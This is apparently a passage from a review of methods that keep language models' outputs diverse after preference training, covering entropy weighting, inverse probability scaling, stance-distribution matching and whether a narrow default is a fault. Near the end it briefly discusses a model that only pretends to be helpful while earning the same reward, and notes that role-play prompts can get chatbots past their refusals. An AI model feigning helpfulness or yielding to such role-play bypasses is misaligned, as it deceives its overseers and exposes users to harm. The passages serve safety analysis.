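*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes a related approach, in which versions of DPO allow two similarly good responses to tie. Training then doesn't push the model to choose arbitrarily between them, for example when they differ only by a synonym.

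### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

The KL penalty has two effects. It keeps the model's responses probable under the starting model, and it keeps the model's own probabilities spread out. Slocum and colleagues give each effect its own weight:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's responses, and $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over those responses. If α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. For two answers, the optimum is

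$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The exponent on the raters' odds is now 1/α instead of 1/β. In the 60/40 example with a β of 0.1, setting α to 1 leaves the second answer at 40 per cent of responses instead of 1.7 per cent. If the second answer starts at 1 per cent, it rises to about 30 per cent instead of falling to 0.018 per cent.

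This is mathematically the same as applying a temperature of α/β to whole responses after ordinary training. It therefore also flattens the starting model's probabilities, which keep nonsense rare. But unlike the usual temperature setting, it has the advantage of keeping responses in the same order of probability, so the most likely response stays the same. The usual setting flattens the probabilities at each token separately, so the risk of a nonsensical token builds up over a long response.

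Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and tested the trade-off between diversity and quality, using three measures of each. In all nine combinations, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO at a raised temperature. In six of the nine, it beat every sampling method they tried, including top-p. Quality still fell as α rose, and the best results came from settings between ordinary training and exact proportionality.

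In the maths tests, a narrow default was useful on problems where the usual approach tends to work. Given up to 128 attempts per problem, plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school maths problems, the new method did 10 per cent better than DPO at 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts.

### Dividing the reward by popularity

To counter the bigger push that ordinary reinforcement learning gives to common answers, Sinha and colleagues proposed inverse probability scaling in January 2026. It divides each answer's reward by its current probability. The ratio of two answers then changes at the rate

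$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (r_i - r_j) - (p_i - p_j)\sum_k r_k$$

If two correct answers have probabilities of 40 and 20 per cent and each earns a reward of 1, the rate is −0.4, so the gap between them shrinks instead of widening. Training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, which here means 50 per cent for each correct answer.

A training program has to estimate these probabilities from a group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples give one correct answer and 4 give the other, each sample with the first answer gets a reward of 1.33 and each sample with the second gets 4.

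Sinha and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 4B with three kinds of puzzle that have many valid solutions, such as finding every causal diagram that fits a set of observations. Models trained with GRPO found 16, 32 and 10 per cent of the valid solutions, while those trained with the scaling found 44, 90 and 61 per cent. The 44 per cent came from the best of 15 combinations of settings and the worst gave 18 per cent, so the gain depends heavily on tuning.

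They also applied the scaling to a small model that writes chemical formulas. In one task, the model found 1,580 different molecules above the stricter of two quality thresholds, compared with 418 for an established method. The extra variety therefore did not come from accepting worse molecules.

None of these rewards came from human preferences, which would raise two difficulties. First, raters' votes determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the predicted votes unchanged, but it turns rewards of 1 and 2 into 11 and 12, so the scaling's target proportions would be nearly equal instead of one to two. Second, the program has to identify when two responses give the same answer, which is easy for diagrams but harder for essays because no two are identical. If it treats 16 essays as 16 different answers, it multiplies every reward by the same number and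 the correction has no effect.

### Setting how often each view appears

Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the proportions directly. Their method, stance-distribution matching, starts from a target $q$, such as half the answers on each side of a question. In its ideal form, it maximises the usual RLHF objective while keeping the model's proportions $p$ close to $q$, with $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ below a chosen limit.

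If $\pi^*$ is the ordinary RLHF optimum, $p^*$ its proportions of perspectives and $s$ the perspective of response $y$, their theorem gives the new optimum as

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \pi^*(y)\, \frac{p_{\text{new}}(s)}{p^*(s)}$$

All responses with the same perspective get the same multiplier. Their relative probabilities therefore don't change, and only the frequencies of the perspectives do. The reason is that any model falls short of the RLHF optimum by β times its divergence from $\pi^*$, and this divergence has two parts:

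$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \sum_s p(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The target restricts only $p$, so the best model can make the second part zero by keeping the responses within each perspective unchanged from the RLHF model.

In the 60/40 example with a β of 0.1, an exact 50/50 target roughly halves the first answer's probability and multiplies the second's by 29. This added variety lowers the reward model's average score by about 0.2. Whether that is a loss of quality is debatable, since 40 per cent of raters preferred the second answer.

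The theorem also means that the method preserves any narrowing within a perspective, such as a habit of using the same few arguments.

The training program differs from the theory. GPT-5.6-Luna rates the stance of each response from 1 to 7, and stances that appear less often than the target earn a bonus. The program pools these ratings across questions, so a model could give one-sided answers to every question and still meet the target, as long as its answers favoured different sides on different questions.

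The results are preliminary. Dierking and colleagues ran two experiments on an SFT-only version of Llama 3 8B. Each rewarded one end of one cultural dimension and set a target for another dimension. In the first, the default probability of the rewarded end rose from 43 to 97 per cent, while the divergence from the target on questions about authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded end rose from 82 to 91 per cent and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mostly because fewer answers were neutral. Because the reward and the target applied to different values, the experiments don't show that a model can keep both a preferred default and a set share of alternatives on the same question.

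*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a similar division, but takes the mix of meanings from pretraining instead of from a developer's target. It reports that this largely prevented the loss of diversity. It also reports that under ordinary post-training the loss can get worse as models grow, which is a reason for caution about methods tested only on small models.

### Comparing the methods

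| | Rare winners (DivPO) | Separate entropy weight | Inverse probability scaling | Stance-distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | More varied | More varied | Not tested | Not tested |
| Meaning | More varied names, cities and jobs | More varied | More distinct solutions | Not tested |
| Perspectives | Not tested | More disagreement between answers | Not tested | Closer to the target |
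| Steerability | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cost in reward | About none for invented people; 6.4% for keywords | Grows with α | None found among high-scoring molecules | Not measured; the rewarded default still grew |
| Largest language model | 8 billion parameters | 7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |

When many answers are equally good, as with invented people or puzzles, training can evidently keep much more variety with little or no loss. When the reward favours some answers over others, keeping variety lowers the reward, and the developer has to decide how much reward to give up.

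The most important gap is in the steerability row, because a model with a varied default might still ignore an instruction to take a particular side. Dierking and colleagues' recognition training restored steerability while mostly keeping the trained default, but they used it on models whose steerability was already damaged. They suggest combining it with stance-distribution matching, which would test for both a varied default and steerability in one model.

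### Is a narrow default a fault?

Paul Christiano argues that a model that is 80 per cent sure a claim is true should say "probably" every time a user asks about it, rather than "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent. The consistent answer reduces variety but gives each user more information, because someone who asked once and got "no" would not know that the model leaned towards "yes".

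This requires a model's probabilities to reflect how likely its answers are to be correct, and preference training can make them less reliable. When Slocum and colleagues tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, the DPO model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well than those of the model before DPO. Raising α made the match better than it was before DPO, with similar accuracy.

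Christiano's argument also applies to some questions of value. Slocum and colleagues think a model should ideally reflect the range of public opinion on how to reduce income inequality. It could do this by recommending a higher minimum wage in 55 per cent of its replies, or by describing all the main proposals and their support in every reply. The second option needs no variety between replies. But a consistent reply can be uninformative, like text-davinci-002's repeated reply that there is no one answer to whether bugs are real.

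Safety is another reason to want a narrow default. If a model gets ten million requests a day, a harmful reply with a probability of one in 100,000 will appear about 100 times. Methods that make all rare responses more likely add to this risk. Setting α at twice β takes the square root of the ratio between two responses' probabilities, so a harmful reply that was a millionth as likely as the usual one becomes a thousandth as likely. DivPO is more selective because its winners must come from the high-scoring group, but this protects users only if the reward model gives harmful replies low scores.

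Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give a more general reason to think that narrowing can make a model safer in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. A pretrained model can predict text by many kinds of author, and they worry that it will predict what a malign AI would write. They want developers to restrict models to safer predictions, such as what trustworthy humans would write, and consider RLHF a possible but uncertain way to do this. On this view, making other kinds of author improbable is a benefit.

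But they also warn that developers can't easily tell which restriction the training has imposed. A helpful AI and one that pretends to be helpful could earn the same reward, and a narrow default around the second would be dangerous. Their case for restricting a model's output also doesn't extend to erasing everything else it can do. They suggest using a KL penalty or mixing pretraining into RLHF so that the model stays capable of more general prediction.

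Narrowing a model's answers is a problem for several uses. People with different values need different answers, and a novelist who asks for ten endings wants ten different ones. Searching over many attempts also works less well when they all fail in the same way. *PRISM* (2026) points out that more varied training examples are not enough to prevent narrowing if training still collapses them into one dominant approach.

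Much of this dispute goes away if we separate a model's default from its steerability. A vegan has little reason to mind a model that suggests meat recipes by default if mentioning the diet once changes the suggestions. A model can always say "probably" when asked for a fact and still give different novelists different endings. In these cases, both sides can accept a narrow default if a plain request reliably changes it.

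Being able to request a particular answer does not settle every disagreement. Many people never state a view, so the default still determines which view they see. Rock-paper-scissors and searches over independent attempts also need variety across repeated responses to the same prompt, which requesting a particular answer does not provide.

Steerability is dangerous when a request is harmful. A prompt that tells a chatbot to play a criminal gets past its refusals because the chatbot follows instructions about whom to imitate. Developers therefore need a single model that refuses harmful requests even when instructed to comply, but still changes the opinions it expresses when instructed to.
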